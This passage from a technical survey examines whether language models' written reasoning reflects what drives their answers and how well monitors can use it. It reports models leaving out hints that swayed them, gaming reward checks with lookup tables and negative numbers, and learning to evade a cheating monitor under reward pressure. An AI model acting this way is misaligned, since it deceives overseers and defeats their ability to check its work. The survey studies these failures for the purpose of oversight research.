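One of the algebra questions says that 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The inserted error changed 24% to 20% in the rationale. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. If it had instead corrected the figure to 24%, its answer would have stayed the same and the test would have counted the rationale as unused, even though the model must process a sentence to correct it.

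The experimenter can prevent such repairs by keeping all the later sentences unchanged. This measures a step's direct effect on the answer, whereas letting the model rewrite the later sentences measures the step's total effect, including its effect on later steps. But keeping the old sentences makes the rationale contradict itself and still end with 7.2%. When the model rewrites them, random sampling will sometimes change the answer even without an inserted error, so the experimenter should also regenerate the text from the same point without the error, as a control.

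Redundant steps cause a different problem. Suppose the rationale in the coin model states its conclusion twice, as Z₁ and Z₂, and the model follows whichever statement it finds. Deleting either one changes nothing, but deleting both removes the model's only basis for its answer. The same thing happens to the information scores:

I(O;Z₁|X,Z₂) = I(O;Z₂|X,Z₁) = 0

although the two statements together carry I(O;Z₁,Z₂|X) = 1 bit. Deleting groups of steps would reveal the dependence, but a rationale with ten steps has 1,023 possible groups.

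An edit can also mislead in the opposite direction, by changing the answer only because the text is strange. *LIFT* (2025) uses truncation as a check on its other measures because truncation avoids unnatural inserted steps. Its score for step i is

log p(o|x,z) − log p(o|x,z₁,…,z_i₋₁)

A rationale that breaks off halfway is unusual too. The second term of the score also forces an immediate answer instead of averaging over the ways the model might have continued, so the score doesn't measure the information in the missing steps. One safeguard is to compute the model's probability for the edited text and discard edits that are far less probable than the original. Another is to have the model regenerate the passage until the content in question is gone, as Macar and colleagues did with the blackmail scenario.

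### Masks and gradients instead of edits

Jia and colleagues wanted measures that would work on any task without a new edit for each one. They require a faithful rationale to be *necessary*, so that changing it changes the answer; *complete*, so that I(X;O|Z) is close to zero; and *sufficient*, so that H(O|Z) is low and the rationale settles the answer.

They measure these properties in three ways.

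- *Entropy.* A separate reference model reads only the rationale, and its uncertainty about the answer measures sufficiency. Using a separate model tests whether the text informs an outside reader.
- *Masked KL divergence.* A mask prevents the answer's tokens from reading some of the earlier text. The divergence D(p(O|X,Z) ‖ p(O|Z)) compares the normal answer distribution with the one after masking the prompt, and a low value indicates completeness. D(p(O|X,Z) ‖ p(O|X)) does the same after masking the rationale, and a high value is meant to indicate necessity.
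- *Gradients.* For each token t, g_t is the size of the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to the numbers that represent the token. It shows how strongly a tiny change in those numbers would affect the answer's probability. The prompt's share of the total measures incompleteness, and the rationale's share measures necessity.

In symbols, the gradient measure of necessity is

Grad-Nec = Σ g_t over the rationale / Σ g_t over the prompt, rationale and answer

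The score adds up gradients across tokens, so it favours long rationales. If every token had the same gradient, a 100-token rationale after a 100-token prompt would score 0.5, and a 900-token rationale after the same prompt would score 0.9 (ignoring the few tokens in the answer).

To validate the measures, Jia and colleagues added hints to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and kept the cases where the hint changed the answer. Four other language models judged whether the rationale acknowledged the hint's influence. The rationale did so in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The entropy and gradient measures also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful. The KL measure of necessity separated the two models just as clearly but incorrectly ranked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B higher.

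One possible reason is that the hint remains in the prompt when the mask hides the rationale. A model that follows the hint can then give the same answer, so the divergence is small even if the rationale discussed the hint openly. Jia and colleagues conclude only that the measure is biased and shouldn't be used alone to rank models.

The successful measures have passed a weak test. Two models can be ranked in only two ways, so a worthless measure has a 50% chance of ranking them correctly. The statistical tests show that the models differ across examples, but not that the measures would rank a third model correctly.

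The KL measure of completeness fails when the answer is almost certain. If a model gives its answer with 99.9% probability on the full input, and masking the prompt lowers this to 1%, the divergence is 6.6 bits. If masking lowers it to 0.1%, the divergence is 9.9 bits. In both cases the model no longer gives its original answer, and the extra 3.3 bits reflect only how confident it is afterwards. In a model trained to repair programs, Jia and colleagues found that the KL measure depended strongly on the answer's entropy but did not consistently rise or fall with it, while the gradient measure changed much more smoothly. They therefore prefer gradients, but describe them as local estimates of sensitivity rather than definitive causal tests.

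### Training the answer to go through the rationale

Jia and colleagues then tried to make models rely more on their rationales. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several responses to a problem and an update makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The responses and rewards stayed the same, and only the update differed:

- The *update mask* stops answer tokens from reading the prompt while the update computes its loss.
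- The *gradient mask* leaves that computation alone but blocks the learning signal along the same connections.
- *CoT gradient* lets only the rationale's token positions contribute directly to changes in the model's weights.
- *FACT* disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt in the most harmful direction it can find, which makes shortcuts from the prompt less dependable.

In one experiment, the small model Gemma3-1B solved arithmetic problems with a hint that a Stanford professor had guessed a certain value, which was right 75% of the time. Ordinary training made the model follow wrong hints increasingly often while rarely mentioning them. All four changes made the rationale mention the hint substantially more often, and CoT gradient also made the model more accurate when the hint was wrong.

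The researchers tested whether the rationale's mentions of the hint affected the answer by changing the hint's value in either the prompt or the rationale. With ordinary training, the answer became increasingly sensitive to the value in the prompt. With CoT gradient and the two masks, the value in the rationale had about as much influence as the one in the prompt, or more.

In another experiment, Gemma3-4B had to repair programs and was rewarded for passing tests it could see. Under every training method, it learned to pass nearly all of these tests by storing the expected outputs in a lookup table, while its success on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%. The rationale almost never revealed the table after ordinary training or training with the gradient mask, but it did so much more often after the other three methods. A model three times as large behaved the same way.

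The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics without any hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 new problems. CoT gradient did not make the model less likely to follow them. But when it did follow a hint, about 90% of its rationales reflected the hint at least implicitly. Under ordinary training, this share declined as training progressed. The training changes therefore exposed shortcuts more than they prevented them. This behavioural evidence is stronger than the improvement in gradient scores, since several of the methods act on gradients directly.

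### Editing a structure that fixes the answer

Readers can often disagree about which answer a free-prose rationale implies. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having models fill in a structure from which a fixed rule computes the answer. In one benchmark, the model marks true-or-false entries in a rubric for grading chemistry answers. In the others, it answers sub-questions about a factual claim, writes a query for a table, or records a program's variables line by line. The researchers corrected the structure if it was wrong and inserted an error if it was right, then asked the model for the answer again.

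The study tested 12 open models with up to 235 billion parameters. It measured how often an answer matched the model's own structure, and how often answers matched both before and after the edit. Averaged over the models, the second rate was lower than the first by about 18 percentage points for the rubrics, 24 each for fact-checking and the program records, and 7 for the table queries.

The largest model, Qwen3-235B, matched its own program record 74% of the time, but matched both the original and the edited record only 16% of the time. The corresponding rates on the rubrics were 83% and 70%. The gap is probably larger for programs because the prompt contains the whole program, so a capable model can work out the output again, while a grade depends on adding up the rubric's entries.

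Ignoring an edit is not always a fault, though. A model that recognizes a false program record and recalculates may well have relied on the record when it was correct. The test does suit the case Somov and colleagues have in mind, where a doctor corrects a checklist and expects the diagnosis to change. Even there the results are discouraging, because models followed inserted errors more reliably than corrections.

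When the models passed the structure to a program that applied the rule, the gap usually fell below 3 points. Somov and colleagues infer that much of the gap arose because the models had difficulty applying the rule without help, although they attribute the failures on program records to a bypass. Using a program also changes what the test measures, because the model only has to copy the structure. This is a good way to enforce reliance on the structure, but it provides less evidence about what the model did unaided.

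They also trained Qwen3-8B to prefer answers that follow the edited structure. On the rubrics, the share of cases that matched both before and after the edit rose from 52% to 73%. On fact-checking, agreement with the model's own structure rose from 72% to 93%, but the share that matched both before and after the edit fell from 31% to 29%. Anyone who looked only at unedited outputs would have concluded that the model had come to rely on the structure.

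### Damaging and deleting single steps

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured confidence instead of waiting for the answer to change. They inserted an error into one step, cut everything after it, and recorded the margin between the model's raw score for the correct answer and its score for the best wrong one. They rejected errors that changed the length by more than two tokens or made the text much less likely. Their measure is the percentage of the margin that disappears:

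NLDD = 100 × (clean margin − corrupted margin) / |clean margin|

They also divide both margins by a constant specific to each model, but the constant cancels in this ratio. A score of 0 means confidence did not change, and a score of 100 means the correct answer lost its entire lead.

| Model | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Logic puzzles (PrOntoQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 96.1 | 84.3 |
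| Gemma-2-9B | 61.5 | −52.5 |

On arithmetic, all three models depended heavily on their written steps, and Ye and colleagues classify the reasoning of Llama and DeepSeek as faithful. They tested 100 problems that the models had solved. When an answer has several tokens, their measure uses only the first. If a tokenizer splits numbers into digits, an error that turns 18 into 19 doesn't change that first token.

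Gemma solved 99% of the logic puzzles and became more confident in the right answer when a step in the rationale was wrong, which gave a score of −52.5. The model's confidence therefore depended on the text considerably, and a KL divergence would have counted the change as an effect. Ye and colleagues, however, interpret the result as evidence that the rationale plays no part in the decision.

They also report a "reasoning horizon" 70–85% of the way through the rationale, after which steps contribute little. Their own counts are less regular, since the most influential step was the fifth of eight for DeepSeek on arithmetic and the last of 16 for two models on logic. As Ye and colleagues acknowledge, these positions are hard to interpret because the text is cut after each error. A small drop can mean that the model didn't need the step or that the earlier steps were already enough.

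Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, instead deleted one sentence at a time and kept the others. This method doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. They tested 16 commercial and open models on up to six tasks. *Step necessity* is the share of deletions that change the answer. On GSM8K it was 9% for GPT-5.4, 5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4% for DeepSeek-V3.2, but 91% for a DeepSeek-R1 model trained for reasoning. On medical questions, deleting a sentence changed Claude's answer less than 2% of the time.

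Different edits, as well as different models, may explain why this seems to contradict the arithmetic result from Ye and colleagues. Deleting "16 − 3 − 4 = 9" from Janet's problem leaves the answer, 18, in the text. If the 9 is instead changed to an 8 and everything after it is cut, a model that continues from there will answer 16. The same model could therefore score zero on the first test and very high on the second.

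Basu and Chakraborty argue that redundancy cannot explain the low scores. They reason that if a model had k independent routes to its answer, necessity would be at most 1/k, so a necessity of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 routes. But the inequality implies at most 1,000 routes. Two routes are enough to bring necessity down to zero, as the coin model with its repeated conclusion shows.

Some of the high scores are doubtful as well. OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 88% when classifying film reviews as positive or negative. When the researchers gave it the review and a single sentence of its reasoning, it repeated its original verdict only 1.6% of the time, although guessing would have matched that verdict about 50% of the time. Most likely, the software failed to read many of its answers. An unreadable answer counts as a changed one, so such failures make a model look more dependent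 on every step. Basu and Chakraborty found and fixed one such error, which reduced Claude's necessity on news classification from 73% to 3.5%.

The paper's most persuasive comparison uses artificial reviews. For three models, necessity was between 3% and 18% when a review contained one clear cue, and between 28% and 35% when it contained conflicting cues. So the test can detect more dependence in the same models when the decision is less obvious.

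### Replacing hidden states

Editing text cannot show where in the network the rationale has its effect. *Activation patching* replaces some of the hidden states in one run with those from another. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, ran each model with and without a rationale, then copied states from the run without it into the positions of the rationale's tokens, one layer at a time. They compared the resulting drop in the answer's log-probability, Δ_Z, with the drop Δ_C from patching the same number of other positions:

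CMI = max(0, Δ_Z − Δ_C) / (Δ_Z + Δ_C)

The formula leaves out safeguards against very small drops. If patching the rationale causes a drop of 3 bits and patching other positions causes a drop of 1 bit, the index is 0.5.

On the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA, the index averaged 0.082 over all layers for Phi-4-mini-reasoning but only 0.0065 for phi-4, a model nearly four times as large with no special training for reasoning. It was zero in every layer of Qwen3-4B. On questions about common misconceptions, the index was close to zero almost throughout. On GSM8K, it tended to be higher for problems with more calculation.

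Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out that the index can be low even when the model uses its rationale. An early layer may copy the relevant information from the rationale to other positions, so patching the rationale's positions in later layers has no effect. Averaging over layers can then make the index very small. A 40-layer model that depends completely on the rationale's positions in one layer, and not at all in the others, would average only 0.025. A clearly positive index is therefore more informative than a low one. Patching can also disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the rationale, and the control positions only partly correct for this.

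### Asking for the answer without a rationale

In the *no-rationale control*, the model is asked for only the answer. If accuracy drops sharply, the model needs to write something before it can do the task, and the filler test should come next to find out whether it needs the content or only the extra tokens. If accuracy holds up, the model can do the task without writing, though it may still use a rationale when it has one.

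Lanham and colleagues used this control to compare models of different sizes. On seven of the eight sets of questions, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems, reasoning changed fewer answers in larger models and on easier sums. How much a model relies on its rationale therefore depends on both the model and the task, and can decrease as models improve.

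The control works only if the model answers without reasoning. Some products reason in hidden text before they reply, so the experimenter has to switch this off and check that the model still gives a readable answer. Basu and Chakraborty report that Kimi-K2.5 classified 79% of film reviews correctly with a rationale and 3% without, and they conclude that it cannot do the task without reasoning. They tried three other prompt formats and got 0% each time. Always answering "positive" would score about 50%, so a score near zero suggests that the model gave no usable answer, not that it lacked the ability.

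Newer models can do much more without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 December, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes or so. For models the institute had tested before, the limit was problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

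In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found that models reason better without a written rationale when their initial training has made them better at predicting text. Some changes in architecture have the same effect. They call the ability to reason without a written rationale an imperfect proxy for monitorability, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

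The argument that long reasoning must pass through readable text applies only to tasks a model can't do without writing out its reasoning. Far more tasks exceed a six-minute limit than a 40-minute one. Success without a rationale doesn't prove that GPT-6 Astra ignores the reasoning it writes, but it removes one reason to assume that the model can't ignore it. Developers who rely on that assumption need to repeat the no-rationale control for each new model, on tasks as hard as the misconduct they want to catch.

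## Changing the prompt and checking what the rationale reports

A model's decision can depend on its rationale even when the rationale omits something else that influenced the decision. In the medical study by Bürger and colleagues, the model's diagnosis depended on its written reasoning, but that reasoning almost never mentioned that the patient's sex had affected the diagnosis. Editing the rationale doesn't reveal such an omission, so researchers change the prompt. They plant a hint in a question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the rationale mentions the hint.

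### Hints that models leave out

Turpin, Michael and colleagues made this kind of test well known in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 a few worked examples in which the correct option was always (A), or added the user's guess to the question. Across 13 reasoning tasks, these changes lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. The models wrote plausible arguments for their wrong answers and did not mention the answer pattern or the user's guess.

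Those models reasoned in writing only because the prompt asked them to. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

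In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X, without planting any hints. Some models consistently answered yes to both questions, or no to both, and wrote a coherent argument each time. This happened for 13% of question pairs with GPT-4o-mini, 7% with Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.14% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode. A general preference for "yes" or "no" would explain the contradictions, but the researchers did not control that preference, so the cause is less certain than with a planted hint.

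### What an omission means in bits

A rationale can have a high information score and still fail to report a hint's effect on the answer. Suppose half the prompts for the fossil question hint at forest. The model argues for forest half the time and desert the other half, with or without the hint. Without the hint, its answer always matches its argument. With the hint, it answers forest after one in five of its arguments for desert, so the hint changes 10% of the answers to hinted prompts.

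In this example, I(O;Z|X) is 0.80 bits out of a possible 0.99. The bypass measure I(X;O|Z) is only 0.05 bits, but it is above zero because the prompt still helps predict the answer when the rationale argues for desert. An evaluator who calculated only I(O;Z|X) would conclude that the rationale accounts for nearly everything.

If a hint changes how often the model gives an answer but not how often it writes each rationale, I(X;O|Z) must be positive. If it were zero, each rationale would lead to each answer equally often with or without the hint, so the hint could change how often the model gives an answer only by changing how often it writes each rationale.

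The argument fails if the hint changes the rationales. The professor's opinion might make the model argue for forest, and the answer might then follow from that rationale. In that case, I(X;O|Z) can be zero even if no rationale mentions the professor. Leaving the hint out of the rationale therefore shows that the hint bypassed the text only if the hint did not also affect the answer through the text.

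### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava argue that the usual hint test counts incomplete rationales as unfaithful. A short text cannot list everything that influenced a computation spread across a whole network, so a rationale may accurately describe part of the model's reasoning and still leave out the hint.

They began by reproducing the standard result with three small open models, three sets of questions and three kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the rationales did not mention the hint. They then replaced these rationales with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 60%. So the text often affected the answer, but that doesn't mean it stated the model's reasons.

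They also gave the models more chances to mention the hint. They sampled 128 rollouts per question, kept the n rollouts with the hinted answer, and counted the c rationales among them that mentioned the hint. Their measure, *faithful@k*, is the probability that at least one of k rationales drawn from the n mentions it:

faithful@k = average of 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor's hint, Gemma-3-4B reached almost 0.9 at k = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. With an answer hidden in metadata, or black squares marking the suggested option, the curves hardly rose.

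Zaman and Srivastava take the steady rise in faithful@k as a sign of incomplete reporting rather than faithfulness that occurs at random. But faithful@k can never fall as k grows. A model that mentions the hint at random in 13% of its rationales would reach 0.89 at k = 16, and one that mentions it in 0.1% would reach only 0.016, which would look flat on a graph. People and monitors usually see one rationale, so the rate at k = 1 matters more for oversight.

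The mediated effect is better evidence. The researchers took silent rationales written with the professor's hint and placed them after the same question without the hint. The hinted answer became more likely for every model and every set of questions, so the hint had worked partly through the text. The direct effect was often about as large as the mediated effect. The direct effect was generally larger with metadata hints, and the mediated effect was generally larger with black squares.

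These results are evidence that a rationale can bear on the answer even when it doesn't mention the hint. That isn't surprising, because a rationale written under a hint tends to argue for the hinted answer, which makes that answer more likely. But the reader still can't tell that a professor's opinion shaped the argument, and for someone who needs to know that, an incomplete rationale is no more useful than an unfaithful one.

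A language model judged whether each rationale mentioned the hint, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The false reports and missed mentions nearly cancel in the overall count, so the true rate would be about 1.16 times the reported one. The model's verdicts on single rationales, however, are unreliable. Zaman and Srivastava repeated their tests with dots and with unlearned reasoning steps on rationales that contained none of the hint's words, and reached the same conclusions.

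### Which answers the hint caused

A hint test also requires determining which answers the hint caused, and this is difficult. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model plays the product manager of a VPN app. The company markets the app as privacy-friendly, but the app collects users' data. The prompt includes a warning that downloads and the manager's promotion may suffer unless the app's description highlights privacy.

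The model recommended privacy as the main selling point. It wrote in its rationale that it had to refuse to use deception to get downloads. Three monitors read the rationale four times each, and only one of the 12 readings found that the pressure had influenced the recommendation. If the pressure did cause the recommendation, the monitors missed something important. But a model might well recommend privacy for this app without the pressure, in which case there was nothing to detect. This run can't show which is true, because nobody can observe what it would have produced without the added sentence.

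Fu and colleagues define *causal recall* as the share of hint-caused answers for which the monitor detects the hint's influence. An answer is hint-caused if it occurs with the hint and would not have occurred without it. Three quantities are observable:

- p₁, the probability of the target answer with the hint
- p₀, its probability without the hint
- s, the share of target answers with the hint that the monitor flags

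If p₁ is greater than p₀, let R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁. Then

max(0, (s + R − 1)/R) ≤ causal recall ≤ min(1, s/R)

The result requires that the model, the sampling settings and the monitor are the same in both conditions, so that only the hint differs.

Suppose a target answer appears in 60 of 100 runs with the hint and 20 of 100 without it, and a monitor flags 30 of the 60 target answers given with the hint. At most 20 of those 60 would have appeared without the hint, so the hint caused at least 40.

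If the hint caused exactly 40 answers and all 30 flags fall on those, causal recall is 30/40, or 75%. If 20 of the flags fall on answers that would have occurred anyway, only ten fall on the 40 that the hint caused, and causal recall is 25%. The hint may also have caused more than 40 answers, if it steered some runs away from an answer they would otherwise have given. Causal recall would still be between 25% and 75%. With 60 hint-caused answers, for instance, it is exactly 50%.

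More runs would make the three percentages more precise but would not narrow the gap between the bounds of 25% and 75%. Reusing the same sampling noise with and without the hint, as Chatzi and colleagues do, would pair up the runs, but the pairing depends on how the sampler turns noise into tokens. It is better to hint at an answer that the model almost never gives on its own, because this narrows the gap. If the target answer appeared in only 2% of runs without the hint, the same monitor's causal recall would lie between 48% and 52%, and if it never appeared, both bounds would be 50%.

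OpenAI's monitorability tests, which Guan, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability*, already used the upper bound as a score. They measure a monitor's sensitivity as min(1, s/R) and multiply it by a term for false alarms to get a combined score called g-mean². Fu and colleagues prove that this sensitivity is the highest causal recall the data allow. In the example it would be 75%, although the true recall might be 25%. According to Fu and colleagues, a research note that Melody Guan, Yuxiang Xie and Bowen Baker released on 20 October 2026 independently derives equivalent upper and lower bounds.

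The choice of bound can reverse a conclusion. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B to describe how hints affected it, then tested it on logic questions with planted answers. They took the hinted runs in which the model did not give the target answer, and multiplied each bound by the share of those runs that the monitor correctly left unflagged. After training, the score based on the upper bound rose by 12.45 points, but the score based on the lower bound fell by 6.22.

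Small samples add a further error. Fu and colleagues sampled eight runs with each hint and eight without, and kept only the cases where the target answer was more frequent with the hint. If the target answer appears 20% of the time with or without the hint, it will still be more frequent with the hint in about 37% of such comparisons. Some hints that pass the filter may therefore have had no effect. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released a different filter, meant to make estimates less sensitive to cases dominated by noise.

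### Predicting answers to related questions

*Counterfactual simulatability* tests whether a rationale helps someone predict what the model would do with a different input. The evaluator does not have to guess in advance which influence the model might hide. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) measure it with a method from Mayne and colleagues (2026).

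A predictor, which is another language model, sees a question and the tested model's answer. It then predicts the tested model's answer to a related question, once without the original rationale and once with it. For example, the original question may ask whether a patient has diabetes, and the related question may describe another patient who differs only in genetic risk. If a_no and a_with are the predictor's accuracies without and with the rationale, the *normalised simulatability gain* is

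NSG = (a_with − a_no)/(1 − a_no)

If the rationale raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 82%, it gains 12 of the 30 possible percentage points, or 40%. The predictor has the original answer with or without the rationale, so a rationale that only repeats that answer should gain nothing. The score depends on the predictor. Lewis-Lim and colleagues avoid the strongest available models because those already predict well without the rationale, which leaves less for it to add.

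The tested model's consistency sets a ceiling on how well its answers can be predicted. If the model answers a question "yes" 60% of the time and "no" otherwise, no predictor can be right more than 60% of the time. For three reasoning models, gains ranged from 30% to 38%, and the ceilings ranged from 64% to 73%.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues then trained these models to use fewer tokens. The gain fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mostly because the models' answers had become less consistent. Before this training, Olmo3-7B relied on blood glucose to predict diabetes, and its rationales named glucose as the deciding factor. After one version of the training, its rationales still treated raised glucose as the main risk, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably, and its gain on those questions fell from 77% to 12%. In most settings, though, the trained models still acknowledged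 biasing information about as often as before, so a test based on planted influences would have missed most of the change.

Rationales can improve predictors' average accuracy but still fail on the cases that matter most. When the related question changed the tested model's answer, the original models' rationales made the predictors 2 to 3 percentage points less accurate, while an ideal predictor would have gained 6 to 10 points. The benefit came from questions where the answer stayed the same. Simulatability also doesn't show that the rationale influenced the answer, since an explanation written afterwards could describe the model's usual behavior well enough to predict its next decision.

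### How the tests compare on labelled rationales

In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 11 methods on the same labelled examples. They collected more than 1,000 rationales from four models on logic, factual, algebra and biology questions. Two experts in language-model reasoning labelled each rationale as faithful or unfaithful, discussed their disagreements, and discarded the cases they could not resolve.

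The table shows how well each method detects unfaithful rationales, measured by F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. The information-gain method uses the model's token probabilities rather than the trained supervisor of Ton and colleagues. The judge is a language model that reads the whole rationale.

| Questions and model | Random guess | Information gain | Inserted error | Judge |
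|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Llama-3.1-8B | 35.4 | 51.2 | 47.9 | 77.7 |
| Logic, Qwen2.5-7B | 37.0 | 42.0 | 38.3 | 64.6 |
| Factual, Llama-3.1-8B | 42.7 | 40.5 | 60.7 | 69.7 |
| Factual, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8 | 57.8 | 38.5 | 76.1 |
| Algebra, Llama-3.1-8B | 37.4 | 20.2 | 66.7 | 67.8 |
| Algebra, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7 | 39.3 | 59.2 | 73.3 |
| Biology, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.8 | 9.5 | 51.6 | 79.2 |
| Biology, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.8 | 41.2 | 53.8 | 69.2 |

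Information gain beat random guessing in only three of the eight rows, while inserting errors beat random guessing in all eight. The margin for inserting errors was largest in algebra, where each step usually depends on the one before. Random guessing is also an easy standard to beat. Across the collection, 389 of 1,183 rationales were unfaithful, so a method that called every rationale unfaithful would score almost 50.

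The judge has the highest score in every row of the table, but it did worse on two closed models not shown there, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On Gemini's biology rationales it scored 42.5, lower than all five editing tests, including deleting steps, which scored 66.7.

The labels limit what this comparison can show. The experts could not observe the models' computations, so they looked for signs in the text, such as skipped steps and selective explanations. A judge can look for the same signs, whereas inserted errors and information gain measure how the answer responds to the text. If a model settled on its answer and then invented a smooth argument for it, the experts might well call the argument faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out that people's ratings of explanations measure plausibility. The low scores for information gain show that it is a poor substitute for an expert's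 reading, but they do not show that the expert's reading is closer to what the model did.

### Separate evidence for each link

Such measurements can diverge widely, as the two case studies by Li and colleagues show. In the study of security analyses, a jury of language models did worse than always choosing the most common label. DeepSeek-14B wrote the analyses, and the researchers also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, on its activations to detect whether its reasoning identified a vulnerability. They then suppressed the direction in the activations that the probe had used.

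This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for each of five random directions. It also removed the identification of a vulnerability from 13 of the 27 analyses that had contained one. The evidence is modest, with p-values of 0.051 for the verdicts and 0.034 for the removed step, but it suggests that something related to the written step affects the answer.

The jury failed for a different reason, which more faithful rationales would not have fixed. Across three models, it labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. It unanimously accepted one analysis in which the model claimed that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory for a copy, causing an overflow. This overflow can't happen, because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character. Stricter instructions made the jury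 reject almost everything.

In the study of false appeals to authority, the monitor made no mistakes, but the search for a mechanism failed. The appeals changed 112 of the answers to 398 questions. Li and colleagues then tried seven times to find where in the network the appeal had its effect, by copying activations from a run without it into a run with it. Only a broad initial scan restored more confidence in the correct answer in changed cases than in controls, and the difference did not replicate on new cases. The rationales mentioned the appeal 73% of the time, but this doesn't establish that the appeal influenced the computation in the way they described. The failed search also doesn't show that the rationales were unfaithful, since the effect may be spread over many parts of the network.

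Li and colleagues therefore want every claim about oversight to come with a *licensing statement*. The statement gives the property claimed and the material examined, such as activations, raw reasoning or a provider's summary. It also marks each link between the model and the monitor as supported by a test, tested but not supported, or assumed. A conclusion is licensed if tests support every link it needs, conditionally licensed if some of those links are assumed and tests support the rest, and not licensed if a test failed to support at least one.

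They give the example of a university that uses DeepSeek-14B as a tutor and worries that it defers to false authority.

| Link | Status | What the university may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Model to rationale | Tested, unsupported | It may not present the reasoning to students as an account of how the model reached its answer |
| Rationale to output | Assumed | It may treat the answer as based on the stated reasoning only on condition that someone tests this |
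| Rationale and output to monitor | Tested, supported | It may use the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases |

The evidence in the last entry supports only the link from output to monitor, not the usefulness of the rationale. The monitor had the correct answer to each question, which a tutor's students would not normally supply, and a rule that ignored the rationale did equally well.

An information score would fill in only one row of this table. If the chain of thought is visible and the prompt is fully recorded, a positive I(O;Z|X) supports the link from rationale to output. It would not help the university determine whether the reasoning omits an appeal to authority, or whether a monitor would notice one.

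## Training a model to raise the information score

So far, evaluators have measured information in models that nobody had trained to score well. A developer can also use the score as a training reward, hoping the model will learn to write rationales that monitors can use. The risk is that training rewards anything that raises the score, whether or not it makes the rationales more useful. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its meaning once it becomes a target.

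Anwar and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect the reward to help. Suppose training raises I(O;Z|X) only by adding text to each rationale, without changing the outputs. An ideal monitor can ignore the added text, so its uncertainty doesn't increase for any property of the output, and it decreases for at least one, though that property may not matter to anyone. Real training also deletes text and changes outputs, and a real monitor may find the new text harder to read. Anwar and colleagues accept that the score is subject to Goodhart's law, so the case for the reward rests on experiments.

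### Three tasks with a way to cheat

They used reinforcement learning on three tasks, each with a flaw in how the reward checks the output.

- *Code.* The model writes short Python programs and earns the reward for passing two tests it can see. A program that passes these but fails a hidden third test counts as cheating.
- *Mathematics.* The checker accepts the right answer to a hard problem, but also accepts any negative number.
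- *Formalization.* The model translates a theorem into Lean and earns the reward if the result compiles, even if it is a trivial statement. Another language model judges whether the translation is faithful.

To ensure that the models would find the flaws, the researchers fine-tuned them on examples of cheating in code and hinted at the flaw in the mathematics prompt. The models were 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The monitor was the same size and received the prompt and the rationale but not the output. In some runs, the model earned an extra reward whenever the monitor detected no cheating, which puts pressure on the model to evade detection. Other runs added the information reward, the group estimate per output token, multiplied by a constant and capped. For comparison, the "true" reward was given only for honest solutions.

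The table shows averages over the last 100 training steps. "Fixed guess" is the accuracy of a monitor that always gives whichever verdict is right more often.

| Task and reward | Score, bits per token | Cheating | Correct | Monitor accuracy | Fixed guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, task only | 0.003 | 95.7% | 3.3% | 92.5% | 95.7% |
| Code, task and monitor | 0.006 | 72.0% | 25.4% | 28.5% | 72.0% |
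| Code, task, monitor and information | 0.043 | 11.9% | 71.2% | 88.9% | 88.1% |
| Code, true | 0.022 | 7.0% | 78.3% | 92.1% | 93.0% |
| Mathematics, task only | −0.17 | 99.1% | 0.6% | 31.9% | 99.1% |
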